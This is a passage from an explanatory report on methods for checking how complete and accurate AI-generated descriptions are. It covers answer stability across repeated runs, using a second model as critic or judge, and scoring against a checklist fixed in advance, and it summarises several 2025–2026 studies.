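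The estimates closely matched held-out answers when the researchers extrapolated to as many as three times the number of queries they had observed. The totals in the table extrapolate to 100 times the observed number, and nobody has checked them at that scale. The method works only for separate, countable items. The researchers add that asking a model directly how many theorems it knows is unreliable because the answers are often inconsistent or exaggerated.

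An unusually long run can also distort the counts. Razniewski and colleagues describe the same problem in shared databases, where one contributor who adds items in bulk inflates the number of items seen only once, which makes the estimated total too high.

### Stable answers

Repeated runs can also show how consistently a model gives the same answer. Asking the model to describe this consistency doesn't work well. *SelfReflect* (Kirchhof, Füger and colleagues, 2026) tested whether 20 models could summarise the range of answers they would give if asked a question many times. Prompting, reasoning and additional training didn't enable them to do so faithfully, but they could when the researchers collected their repeated answers and put them in the prompt.

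*When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (Ding, 2026), the largest of these tests of stability, analysed 265,000 answers that 53 graduate students had collected from three sizes of GPT-4.1. The questions came from GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level multiple-choice science questions, and from a mathematics competition. Stability was the share of 50 answers to the same question that matched the most common one, and its rank correlation with whether that answer was correct ranged from 0.20 to 0.59.

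Answer stability worked worst for the full-size GPT-4.1. In 77% of its GPQA results, at least 80% of the model's answers agreed, but 48% of those stable answers were wrong. For the smaller GPT-4.1 mini, tested on 50 GPQA questions, correctness correlated at 0.31 with stability and 0.21 with stated confidence, but with so few questions the difference could be due to chance.

An informal test that an engineer posted on a forum in 2026 looks far more encouraging. The engineer asked four models 640 questions about sports leagues. Stability predicted the accuracy of numerical answers almost perfectly (an R-squared of 0.995), while stated confidence had almost no relation to it (0.02). Part of the link between stability and accuracy comes from how the test measured them. If four of five answers are right, a fifth that is far off lowers both the average accuracy and the stability. The 0.995 figure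 also leaves out topics on which a model had declined a simpler question, including some where a model had repeated the same wrong guess. Ding's results are better evidence of what to expect on hard questions.

Stability can also mislead about completeness. A model that explains the same six of a table's ten columns in every run is perfectly stable but only 60% complete, and the Lincoln–Petersen formula would estimate its completeness at 100%.

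### A different model as critic

Using a critic from another company avoids a model's bias towards its own description, but the two models may share misconceptions. In a small follow-up, Ding looked at 15 GPQA questions that both GPT-4.1 and Claude Haiku 4.5 got wrong. They chose the same wrong option on 10, about twice as often as expected by chance.

An outside critic also needs checking. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) explains that the share of answers a judge accepts is generally a biased estimate of the share that are correct, and that correcting the bias requires cases graded by both humans and the judge. Choi and colleagues calculated whether using a judge with this correction saves any human grading. They had eight models judge each other's answers, giving 56 pairs, and compared the number of human grades needed to correct each judge's estimate with the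 number needed if humans graded a random sample directly.

Using a model as the judge reduced the number of human grades needed in only 6 of the 56 pairs on text questions, and in none on questions with images. Claude Sonnet 5 judged about 84% of GPT-5.5's answers correctly, but accepting every answer would have been right about 81% of the time. Correcting Claude Sonnet 5's verdicts would take about four times as many human grades as checking GPT-5.5 directly. The best pair was GPT-5.5 judging Llama 3.1 8B, a much weaker model, which needed about 30% fewer human grades than direct checking. These figures leave out the work of finding enough wrong answers to measure the judge's errors.

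All of this concerns accuracy on multiple-choice questions. To check completeness, a second model is probably more useful if it writes its own description of the subject, without seeing the first, than if it critiques the first. Anything correct that only one description mentions is a gap in the other. The overlap between them also gives an upper limit on how complete they are together. This limit is likely to be more informative than one from two runs of the same model, if the two models share fewer blind spots.

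### A checklist fixed in advance

A checklist makes it possible to measure completeness by counting the items the model has filled in. For a data table, it might ask for each column's meaning, data type, unit and source, and ask which columns people should not use. If the company writes the list before the model starts, the model can't raise its score by leaving items it failed to find off the list. People can also inspect the list, correct it and reuse it for other tables.

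The score overstates completeness when the checklist omits things users need. Suppose the checklist covers 80% of what users need, and a description correctly fills in 90% of the checklist but contains nothing else of use. The description scores 90% but contains only 72% of what users need. The company can estimate the checklist's coverage by having experts who haven't seen it write down what they would want to know about a random sample of tables, then counting how much of that the checklist includes.

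If a model drafts the checklist, experts should add any items it leaves out. The model that fills in the checklist can also be wrong about whether an item is present, or enter a guess. A reviewer can estimate how often these mistakes occur by checking a random sample of the filled-in items, and each item takes much less time to check than a whole description.
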